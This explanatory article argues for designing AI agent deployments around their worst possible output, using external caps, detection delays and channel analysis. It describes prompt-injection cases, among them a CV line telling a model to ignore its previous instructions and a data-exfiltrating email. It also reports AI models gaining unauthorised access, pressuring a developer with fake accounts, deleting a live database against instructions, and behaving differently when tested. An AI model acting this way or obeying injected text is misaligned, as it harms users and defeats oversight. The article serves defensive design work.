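# Designing AI deployments around their worst possible output

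## What does it mean to design a deployment around its worst output?

Worst-case output analysis is a way of making AI systems safe to use. Before deploying a system, its owners ask what harm its worst possible output could cause in that setting. They then change the setting until that harm would be tolerable. They do not need to know how often the system errs. The practice matters most for AI agents, which use a large language model to operate other software as well as to write text.

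Suppose an online shop lets such an agent handle customer service and issue refunds. To find out how often the agent gets a refund wrong, the shop can check a thousand past conversations and count the mistakes. The share it finds is the agent's *error rate*. But the shop can't work out from any number of transcripts how much money the agent could pay out if every one of its decisions were as bad as possible. That amount depends on the payment system's settings (the largest refund it accepts, how many it accepts in an hour, and which accounts it will pay into) and on how long it takes a person to notice.

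Shops faced the second question long before they had AI. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a human support worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some customers to get round them, for example by claiming that a refund never arrived or by threatening harm, so the software limits how much the worker can give out. OpenAI recommends placing the same controls on an AI agent as on a human in the same job.

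### Terms

An *output* is anything the model produces, such as a sentence to a customer, a refund request or a file. A *deployment* is the model in one particular use, together with the tools, passwords, data and people around it. The same model can be harmless in one deployment and disastrous in another, so the analysis always covers the whole deployment, not just the model.

An *output channel* is any route by which outputs affect the world. The refund agent's obvious channel is the payment system, but the chat window is also one, because the agent might use it to promise money the shop does not owe or reveal another customer's address.

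An *external safeguard* is a limit that ordinary software, hardware or procedure enforces outside the model, and that holds whatever the model outputs. For example, payment software can reject any refund larger than the price of the order. Instructing the model never to refund more than that price is not an external safeguard, because it works only if the model obeys.

Two measures of loss correspond to the shop's two questions. *Expected loss* takes each possible failure, multiplies its frequency by its damage, and adds up the results:

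expected loss = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where f is how often a failure happens in some period and d is what it costs each time. *Worst-case loss* is the damage done if the system produces the most harmful outputs its deployment lets through, until someone stops it:

worst-case loss = the largest D(a), for a in A

Here A is the set of all output sequences that could get past the external safeguards before someone steps in, and D(a) is the damage that sequence a would do. The second formula leaves out frequency but still depends on the *detection delay* (the time between a harmful output and someone stopping or correcting the system), because a longer delay allows longer sequences into A.

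Two agents can have the same expected loss but very different worst cases. An agent that wrongly pays out $100 every week and one that loses $1 million once in 10,000 weeks both have an expected loss of $100 a week, but the second agent's worst single failure is 10,000 times larger. A year's trial of the second agent would almost certainly not reveal that failure. Although a low expected loss does not cap the worst case, a shop that caps its worst-case loss over a given period also caps its expected loss over that period, however bad the model turns out to be, because an average cannot exceed a maximum.

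A deployment is a *low-stakes deployment* if a small number of outputs cannot do unacceptable damage, and the goal is to make the deployment low-stakes. The shop has to decide for itself what counts as unacceptable, because the analysis does not settle that.

### The model as an open door

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, considers a language model that calls tools or APIs (interfaces through which one program operates another). An attacker can coerce the model into using them, so he says the impact of an attack is the worst that could come of "giving an attacker direct access to those tools/APIs". To work out how bad the outputs could be, the shop should therefore ask what its least honest customer could do with the model's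 login. This is a question about payment software, which engineers know how to answer.

The reason for this rule is a weakness called *prompt injection*, in which a model follows text in material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may comply. Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers fixed it by building queries so that the database can never read user text as a command. The same fix doesn't work for a language model, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. David C concludes that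 prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

Filters that screen incoming text offer limited protection. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 email that looks like routine office correspondence about a restructuring. It contains instructions for the reader's AI assistant to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system", along with a claim that the assistant is fully authorised to do so. In testing, the attack worked half the time. According to OpenAI, filters usually miss such messages because detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

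The NCSC rule ignores how often a model resists attacks. OpenAI also reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model's safety training leads it to refuse. A shop that follows the rule doesn't count such refusals as protection. That seems right for this purpose, because training changes how often attacks succeed, and the rule concerns what happens when one does. OpenAI has a separate safeguard for attacks that succeed in convincing the agent. When the agent is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, separate software either blocks the transmission or shows it to the user for confirmation.

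The harm an agent can do then depends on what it can reach. OpenAI notes that the agent in Atlas, its AI browser, can do most of what a user does in a browser, so a successful attack could make it forward a sensitive email, send money or delete files in the cloud. The refund agent can reach far less. But the rule covers tools and APIs, and output channels also include what the agent tells customers. If it gives a customer dangerous advice on repairing a toaster, the shop still has to count the injury, even though no one has misused an API.

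### How much pessimism, and on what grounds

An attacker is one of several reasons to assume the worst, and people often confuse these reasons. Buck Shlegeris (2021) distinguishes several of them in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. Each justifies a different degree of pessimism and calls for a different reply to a critic who finds the bad case far-fetched.

Sometimes a person or a system is optimising against you. Shlegeris imagines ten smart people checking the proposals of an AI whose aims conflict with theirs. The AI will probably find something harmful that they miss. You aren't safe just because only a tiny share of possible actions would be disastrous, since the opponent is searching for exactly those. For the same reason, blocking some of the opponent's options achieves little while others stay open. The critic has to show that nobody is searching, or that the bad action does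 not exist or is too hard to find.

In other cases, bad outcomes are common among the possibilities, though nothing is searching for them. Shlegeris's example is the training of AI models. Training does not search for a dangerous model, so if half the models it might find were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be a half. How common the bad cases are therefore matters a great deal, and the argument with the critic is about that number. This is expected-loss reasoning with pessimistic estimates, so it does not justify treating a rare failure as certain.

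A third reason to design for the worst case is that designers don't know which case they will face. Cryptographers design for an eavesdropper who reads every message, although they know that usually nobody is listening, because they would rather not depend on an assumption that might fail. A method that is secure against this eavesdropper also works in every milder case. If no method is secure, they learn that they must keep eavesdroppers out by some other means. Designers can adopt this pessimism as a working assumption while admitting that the worst case is unlikely, and they should give it up if it makes the problem impossible to solve.

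Shlegeris adds another reason, which he calls "Murphyjitsu". A plan may be able to fail in a hundred unusual ways, each too unlikely to worry about alone. If these failures were independent and each had a one per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A limit on the output channel helps here because it covers failures that nobody has listed. For example, the shop's cap on refunds applies regardless of why the agent tries to overpay.

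These differences affect the design. Suppose the shop caps each refund at $100 but doesn't limit the number of refunds. If the shop is worried only about honest mistakes, the cap may be enough, because a confused agent will probably make a few bad refunds rather than ten thousand (though the shop should check for software faults that repeat the same request). Once customers can profit from misleading the agent, they will look for the missing limit first, and the shop has to assume they will find it, even after a year without trouble. If an agent only sorts the shop's own stock records, which no outsider can alter, its owner may still assume the worst out of ignorance, but could reasonably relax as knowledge improves.

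Designing around the worst output doesn't require believing that disaster is likely. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with distinguishing when to believe that things will go badly from when to direct effort at the scenarios where they do. A shop that caps refunds has chosen to prepare for a bad outcome without having to judge it likely.

### Limits around the network and limits inside it

Computer scientists also bound what an AI system can do by proving limits on the neural network's outputs, a method that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks*, Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2017) take a network and a set of permitted inputs defined by linear inequalities, and compute an interval guaranteed to contain every output the network can give on those inputs. To find the upper end of the interval, their algorithm climbs towards a high output by following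 the network's slope. When it can climb no further, it uses an exact solver to check whether any permitted input gives an output that is higher by more than a small tolerance. The climb resumes from any such input the solver finds, and once the solver proves that none exists, the current output plus the tolerance is a certified upper bound. For a network that controls a car, such a bound could show that the network never pushes the throttle past its rated limit.

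Researchers have since extended these methods considerably. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) survey the main families, which draw on reachability analysis, optimisation and search. An annual competition now compares the tools. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, which discourages guessing. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem.

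Worst-case output analysis treats the model as a black box that might output anything, and puts the limits in the payment system, the network connection or the approval procedure. For the refund agent there is little choice, because verifying the model itself would mean proving that, for every message a customer could write, it grants a refund only if the customer deserves one. Nobody can state that condition as an inequality.

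Where a proof is possible, though, it has an advantage over checks at run time, which Dutta and colleagues point out can add heavy overhead and may not allow a graceful recovery. A shop can reject a refund and apologise later, but a robot arm halted halfway through a movement may already be in an unsafe position. For the car, an engineer could sensibly prove the bound on the network and also fit a limiter to the throttle, in case the proof relied on a wrong description of the inputs.

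### What governments advise, and the status of the name

On 1 May 2026, six national cyber agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Until standards and evaluation methods mature, it tells organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

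Its hypothetical scenarios show why. In one, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and, for convenience, gives it wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and starts altering contracts and approving payments. The audit logs look normal because every action is recorded under a trusted identity. The broad permissions let the attacker do more damage each hour, and the normal-looking logs let the attack continue for longer. In another scenario, an attacker compromises a support-ticket agent through a poorly vetted scheduling component, then reaches the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A company that had examined only its refund agent, and carefully limited what customers could persuade it to do, would have defined the deployment too narrowly.

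The guidance is only partly worst-case analysis. It also recommends adversarial training, filters against prompt injection, and classifying an agent's actions by likelihood as well as by impact and reversibility. Like a cryptographer's, its pessimism is mostly a response to poor knowledge, and it is meant to end once standards improve. David C's pessimism has no such end point, because better standards would not give a language model a boundary between instructions and data.

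"Worst-case output analysis" describes this practice but is not an established standard. No one can certify a deployment against it, and the people who do it mostly use other names. Security engineers talk about limiting the "blast radius" of a failure, a phrase that appears in the six-agency guidance. The NCSC applied the phrase to credentials in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the NCSC's advice to count an agent's keys and logged-in sessions as part of its blast radius, and not to rely solely on safeguards built into the model. The NCSC also warned that agents may discover weaknesses in the technical controls around them, so an owner has to check that an external safeguard works regardless of what the model outputs. It called the advice interim, with formal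 guidance still in preparation.

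## Why not rely on measured error rates?

A shop might see no need for caps if its refund agent almost never made a bad payment, but it would first want evidence that bad payments are that rare. The natural evidence is a long run of tests without a failure, and a short calculation gives how low a failure rate the shop can infer from such a run.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose the agent fails with the same probability p on every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance that n trials all go well is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves open, set that chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

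(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. If the true rate were above 3/n, tests of this size would turn up at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time, so the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than that. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

By this rule, 10,000 clean tests still allow a failure rate of 0.03 per cent, or 300 failures in a million actions. If each failure costs $100, the total is $30,000, which a large shop may be able to afford. But 10,000 clean tests offer little reassurance if a single failure can empty the shop's bank account.

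Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the total needed rises to about 4.7 million. Someone also has to judge each result. At two minutes per conversation, three million conversations take 100,000 hours, or roughly 50 years of one person's work. The shop could have another model do the judging, but it would need to know how often that model misses a bad refund and whether the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

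The rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. An agent that passes 10,000 tests may never fail. But an agent that fails 100 times in a million would also pass all of them more than a third of the time, so the shop could not tell from the results which of the two it had bought.

### The argument from aviation

Long before AI agents existed, aviation engineers found that very low failure rates take too long to measure by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center considered flight software that may have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A tester running one copy of software that just met this limit would wait an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, for the first failure. Testing 10,000 copies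 at once would still take about 114 years, and budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

Butler and Finelli's projections from data on six programs suggest that fixing each bug as it appears would take far too long to reach the target failure rate. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Across the six programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

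The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion, also in 1993, by calculating what a failure-free record predicts. If a tester starts out knowing nothing about a system and treats every possible failure rate as equally likely, then after t hours without a failure, the probability of a further s hours without one is t/(t + s). A thousand hours without a failure therefore give a 50% chance of getting through the next thousand, and only a 10% chance of getting through the next nine thousand. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies the 50% case to airliners. To support a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by testing alone, an engineer would have to run the system for about 115,000 years without a failure.

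*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but that the standard's writers recognise how difficult it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way.

AI agents may not need to meet an aviation target. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no particular number would make sense for AI alignment, because the field lacks historical failure rates, well-defined ways of failing and stable conditions. Navaie thinks the evidence should instead get stronger as the possible failure gets more severe and harder to undo. A refund agent doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near as low as one in a billion, but a shop that reads its own transcripts couldn't verify even one in a million.

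Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives only one input a day in use, and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes about 16 months instead of a million years. They doubted that many real systems were like this. But the exception matters more for AI than it did for aircraft, because a language model's developer can run thousands of copies at once and have software read the results, and so can count failures on a scale that flight engineers could not.

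Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a scan of about 481 million transcripts of the company's Claude models. The scan found four serious incidents, or one in 120 million, in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real outside system. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by a single outside partner. The models had been told in the tests' instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. An earlier scan covered only the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. It found three of these four incidents, or one in 47,000. Both rates are correct, but they differ by a factor of about 2,500, and a company about to give an agent internet access would be unwise to plan around the lower one.

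### Why tests of AI systems are poor samples

The calculations so far assume that the tests are independent draws from the cases the system will handle in use. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, this requires testers to pick cases at random in proportion to real use, reproduce the real environment, and reliably tell a pass from a failure. The future must also resemble the past. Independence alone is easy to get wrong. If a shop generates 10,000 test conversations from 100 templates, the conversations within each template may all succeed or fail together. The test then gives little more evidence than 100 trials, and even if it finds no failures, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 per cent.

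The inputs to an AI system often change after release. A shop may test its agent on a year of ordinary complaints, then start selling in another country or recall a faulty product, and receive many messages unlike any in the test. The test results put no limit on the failure rate for these new messages. Similarly, a model that does well on average over its training examples is not guaranteed to do well on inputs that were rare or missing in training. If the model is in a position to do quick and irreversible damage, a single failure on such an input is enough to cause it, so good average performance cannot establish that the deployment is safe.

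On unfamiliar inputs, a model may simply get confused or, worse, competently pursue a goal its developers never intended. Developers can train a second model to search for inputs that trigger either kind of failure, and this finds cases that random sampling would miss. But even if the search finds nothing, such inputs may still exist. Navaie points out that the possible inputs to a capable AI system are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can cover them. He considers the 0.1 per cent of cases that a model fails more informative than the 99.9 per cent it passes. That seems right for someone designing a deployment, since the failed cases give some idea of the possible damage.

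Attackers make test samples less representative, because they choose their inputs after seeing how the model responds. Suppose that a shop's tests show the agent refusing a certain trick 999 times in 1,000. Someone who can try the trick 3,000 times has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice attackers do better than this, because they drop the wordings that fail and improve the ones that nearly worked. Once somebody finds a wording that works reliably, they can use it repeatedly or publish it. The agent then fails on that wording close to 100 per cent of the time, and the 0.1 per cent measured in testing no longer predicts how often the trick will work.

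A third difficulty, with no real parallel in flight software, is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, in which case the tester measures the wrong behaviour. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it *evaluation awareness*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend).

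On the most pessimistic reading, a model would misbehave only when it did not classify its input as a test, and it would classify 96 per cent of tests correctly and never mistake ordinary use for a test. If 10,000 tests found no failures, only 400 of them would be evidence of how the model behaves with customers. The rule of three would then put the upper limit on its failure rate at 0.75 per cent, 25 times the 0.03 per cent that the tester would calculate from all 10,000.

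A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought, though. Anthropic's own audit counted only transcripts in which evidence from the model's internal workings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. These were 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct a measured failure rate for evaluation awareness.

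During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. The lower failure rate should carry over to real use if training caused it, but may not if awareness did. Tests could also overstate the failure rate, since a model that believes it is in a simulation may take less care than it would with a real customer.

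### Getting more from a small test

Measurement is still useful, and a test can show more than the rule of three suggests if the testers already know something about the system. Bloomfield and Rushby describe engineers who have examined a system's design and are 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults. For them, n hours without a failure make another 10n likely, whereas a tester with no prior knowledge could offer only even odds on another n. The engineers also don't have to justify the system's whole life at the start. While only a few copies are running, they might need confidence in only the first 100,000 hours, for which 10,000 failure-free hours of testing are enough. The first year's record then helps to justify a second year of operation.

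However, most of the confidence in this example comes from the examination, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to understand a machine-learning model's inner workings well enough for that. Engineers can examine payment software this thoroughly, so the tenfold gain is available for the refund cap but not for the agent behind it, which is a good reason to rely on the cap for safety.

An ordinary test records only whether each query produced a bad output, so a query with a one in ten thousand chance of producing one may look safe when tried once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates that chance for each query and calls it the query's *elicitation probability*. The estimate comes from sampling many of the model's outputs for the same query, or from reading off the probability the model assigns to one particular bad output.

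Much of the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. The researchers found that these top values rise regularly as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. Their method assumes that −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. They fit this pattern to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger n.

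Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has reduced the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its earlier value. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent falls to about 2.67 at 10,000 queries and about 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest query in a deployment of 100,000 should therefore have about a 1.7 per cent chance of producing the bad output. A developer who had tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would very probably have seen nothing wrong.

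Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that tried to get Claude models from 2024 to give instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst query among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried for this task, 72 per cent were. About a third of the forecasts were too low, and a simpler statistical method forecast too low more than twice as often. The approach also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, though the researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

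A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, but for rare failures such a forecast is far more useful than a test that finds no failures. The forecasts' limited scope is a bigger problem. The largest deployments in the experiments were 1,000 times the size of the test, while companies serve billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but checking this would be too expensive. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may use a model in new settings. Testers also have to specify the bad behaviour in advance, because they can't measure the elicitation probability of a failure they haven't thought of.

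Some of these limits are less severe if a company keeps forecasting after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use to estimate how close the model is to an unwanted behaviour and how much longer it can run at low risk. A shop could use these estimates to decide when to pause its agent.

### When an average is enough

For some work, the owner needs only the average. Suppose the shop uses a model to label a million product photographs a year, and correcting a wrong label costs $1. If the model mislabels 1 per cent of photographs, the expected cost is $10,000 a year. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is only about $100, so the bill will almost always fall between $9,700 and $10,300. The error rate is also easy to measure. A sample of 10,000 labels containing 100 errors gives an estimate of 1 per cent, give or take 0.2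 percentage points. A worst-case analysis would add little except the reassurance that correcting even a million wrong labels would cost $1 million.

This works because the outputs are numerous, small, independent and reversible, and it can stop working if any of those conditions fails. If the errors come all at once, say because a software update breaks the labelling in one year out of a hundred, the expected cost is still $10,000 a year, but the shop pays nothing for 99 years and $1 million in the other. If a wrong label leads a customer with an allergy to eat the wrong food, the shop cannot correct the mistake for $1. If one label in the million could cost as much as all the others put together, the sample of 10,000 would probably not contain it.

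Error rates have other uses that a damage limit can't replace. A shop needs them to choose between two models, to notice that an update has made its agent worse, and to decide whether the agent is worth having. An agent that wastes $5 a day and one that wastes $1,500 a day may both stay under a daily cap of $2,000, but only the first is likely to pay for itself. In probabilistic risk assessments, engineers also combine the failure rates of many components to find a plant's weak points.

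The shop can use a measured error rate to estimate how often wrongful refunds will occur, and a cap to limit the loss from each one. Suppose the payment software caps each refund at $100, and the agent has passed 10,000 independent tests without a wrongful refund. If the test cases resemble the real ones, the shop can be 95 per cent confident that its expected loss is at most 0.0003 × $100, or three cents per action. If a customer then finds a trick that works every time, the three-cent estimate no longer holds, but the software still limits each refund to $100. With only the cap, the shop could not know whether to expect a $100 loss once a year or several times an hour.

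## How is the worst case of a deployment worked out?

A cap on each refund limits the damage from one bad decision. To find the worst-case loss of the whole deployment, the shop also has to work out how many bad decisions could get through before someone stopped the agent, and what the agent could do besides paying refunds. The procedure has seven steps:

1. List every output channel.
2. For each channel, find the most harmful thing anyone could do with it.
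3. Count only the safeguards that hold whatever the model outputs.
4. Multiply the damage one output can do by the number of outputs that all copies of the agent could issue before someone stopped them.
5. Check whether any channels could do more harm together than separately.
6. Compare the result with the loss the shop can tolerate.
7. If the result is too high, change the deployment and start again.

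### Listing the channels

The list should cover everything the agent can do, which is usually more than it does in normal work. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) compares an agent's unused permissions to unused credit at a bank. When a bank estimates how much it could lose on a customer with a credit line, it includes some of the credit the customer hasn't used yet. Unused permissions count too, because an attacker can use them. If the refund agent's login also allows it to change prices, price changes belong on the list even if the agent has never made one.

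Some channels are hard to spot. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, an agent that works on files in a folder the user has chosen. Software around the agent allowed network traffic only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs in order to work. Someone outside the company showed that a malicious file in the folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the software let them through because the address was approved. Anthropic concluded that approving an address means approving every function available there. The entry on the shop's list should therefore be "upload files to any account with this provider" rather than "contact this provider".

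The worst case also includes what the agent tells customers. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when their chatbots invent answers that sound like company policy. Running the agent can itself be expensive. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on limiting what agents spend, cites an engineering organisation that used up its annual AI budget in four months.

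### Which safeguards count

The most harmful thing the agent could do with the payment channel is pay the largest refund the software accepts, as often as it allows, to people who are owed nothing. The shop then has to decide which of its limits would still work if the agent tried this.

A cap in the payment software limits the worst case if it applies to every request the agent's login can make, but the agent's instructions don't limit it. *Bounded Loops* cites a case from July 2025 in which an agent deleted a live database during a code freeze (a period when nobody may change the software). The agent had acknowledged an instruction not to touch the live system, but nothing in the software enforced it.

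That paper also reports a defect in the researchers' own system, which they found after they had proved their results. Everything an operator could inspect looked correct. They say the only question that would have revealed the defect was which test fails if someone deletes the enforcement. The shop can ask this about its own cap. On a test copy of the payment system, an engineer uses the agent's login to request a refund just above the cap and checks that the software rejects it. The engineer then removes the cap and runs the test again, which should now fail if it was really testing the cap.

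Human approval is harder to classify. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93 per cent of the agent's requests for permission, and that they paid less attention as the requests piled up. The approval rate alone doesn't show that they let harmful actions through, because most of the requests may have been fine. But someone who approves refunds by reading the agent's summary of each case is relying on the model's output. The shop should count approval as a safeguard only if the approver has time to check each refund against records that the agent cannot alter, and even then the approver can make mistakes.

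### The refund agent in full

Suppose the payment software caps each refund at $200 and accepts up to 100 refunds an hour from each copy of the agent. The shop runs five copies, and it takes six hours for someone to notice a problem and stop them. The most they could pay out is:

$200 × 100 × 5 × 6 = $600,000

Each number in this calculation should be the worst value, not a typical one. An attack that causes more harmful actions may also hide the evidence and gain wider access, so several factors get worse at once. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a customer-service agent, using illustrative numbers. Multiplying the average values of the factors gave an expected loss of $838 per customer session, but the actual average in the simulation was $1,775 because the bad values tended to occur together.

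Multiplying by five assumes that all the copies fail at the same time. Copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest. In the same simulation, a single agent needed $2,245 of protection against its recoverable losses. In a group of 256 agents that failed independently, each needed only $153, because their bad sessions rarely coincided. When the 256 agents shared a model, each needed $782. A worst-case analysis is stricter and doesn't lower the amount per agent when there are many copies, because an attacker can try the same trick on every one. The harm from many copies can add up over a long delay even if each agent does little. California alleges in a lawsuit that 700 OpenAI agents took 17,600 actions in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face over two and a half days, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California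 Sent the Bill* (2026).

The detection delay ends when someone stops the system, not when the first warning appears. An example is the 2012 failure at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, which involved ordinary software rather than AI. The US markets regulator, the SEC (2013), found that a faulty router sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million. Before trading opened that day, an internal system had sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight also had no working control to block orders once the firm as a whole had exceeded its limit.

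The refund agent needs such a control, so the shop adds a shared cap of $5,000 a day for all five copies. This cuts the worst case to $10,000. The six hours can straddle midnight, so an attacker could use up two days' allowances. A cap on any 24-hour period, instead of each calendar day, would cut the worst case to $5,000.

The copies also have to share a single running total. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that delegate work to one another, requires the system to update the amount used before each action goes ahead. Otherwise, once the shop has paid out $4,800, all five copies could see $200 remaining and each pay it, for a total of $5,800.

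The shared cap changes which other improvements are worth making:

| Deployment | Worst case without the shared cap | Worst case with the shared cap |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies, six-hour delay | $600,000 | $10,000 |
| Ten copies, six-hour delay | $1.2 million | $10,000 |
| Five copies, one-hour delay | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Five copies, 60-hour delay (a weekend) | $6 million | $20,000 |

Cutting the delay from six hours to one lowers the worst-case loss by $500,000 if there is no shared cap, but makes no difference if there is one, because five copies at full speed can pay out the capped amount of $5,000 in three minutes.

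The expected loss is a separate calculation. If the agent handles 2,000 refunds a day and gets 0.5 per cent of them wrong, at a cost of $40 each, the shop loses:

2,000 × 0.005 × $40 = $400 a day

The original worst case of $600,000 equals 1,500 days of these ordinary errors.

If the average refund is $40, the 2,000 daily refunds come to $80,000, and a $5,000 cap would stop the agent after about 125 of them. The shop therefore has to repeat the steps. Suppose 1,900 of the daily refunds are for goods the warehouse has already checked in. The payment software can match these against the warehouse's records and pay only what the shop owes. The other 100, mostly for parcels that customers say never arrived, come to about $4,000. If the shared cap applies only to these, the agent can do its normal work and the worst case is still $10,000, provided the agent can't alter the warehouse's records.

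The six-hour delay needs the same scrutiny. If the shop's alarm responds only to a sudden jump in refunds, a thief who takes $1,000 a day may go unnoticed until the quarterly accounts and take $90,000 over 90 days. The shop can use six hours in its calculation only if someone compares every unmatched refund with the courier's records at least every six hours. David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts to perfect an attack. That may shorten the delay, but the shop shouldn't count on it, because an attacker might succeed on the first attempt.

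### Channels that do more harm together

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out that an agent can do damage through a series of actions that are each safe on their own. Suppose the shop wants the agent to follow up on complaints, so it gives the agent an email tool and access to the records of all 200,000 customers. With only the email tool, the agent could send embarrassing messages in the shop's name. If it had only the records, it could reveal some of them in chat, one conversation at a time. With both, it can send the whole customer list to a stranger in one message.

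The refund cap doesn't affect this. The agent still can't pay out more than $10,000, but that is no longer the deployment's worst case.

It is better to report the worst case as two figures, $10,000 and 200,000 exposed records, than to convert the leak into dollars. Adding up fines, legal fees and the cost of notifying customers would estimate the shop's own bill, but would leave out harm to customers, such as what happens to one whose violent former partner learns their new address. Nagaraj and Lee argue that no exchange rate between an exposed customer record and a dollar is defensible, and that anyone who picks one is hiding a value judgement inside a constant. Keeping the figures separate also makes it obvious that a lower refund cap would not reduce the number of records exposed.

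Ten channels form 45 pairs, and far more combinations of three or four. The shop can shorten the search by pairing each source of sensitive information with each way of sending something out. It should also include any other agents that its agent can give work to. *Bounded Agents* proves that possible damage cannot grow along a chain of agents if each one passes on no more than its own access and remaining damage budget. But the proof relies on a damage score that engineers assign to each resource separately. An email tool and a customer database might each get a low score, so the shop would still have to look for dangerous combinations itself.

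### Christiano's definition of low stakes

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano mathematically defined a low-stakes setting to isolate the research problem of finding a good objective for training an AI system. When the stakes are low, developers can let a model make mistakes in new situations and then retrain it on them, so they don't have to foresee every unusual situation.

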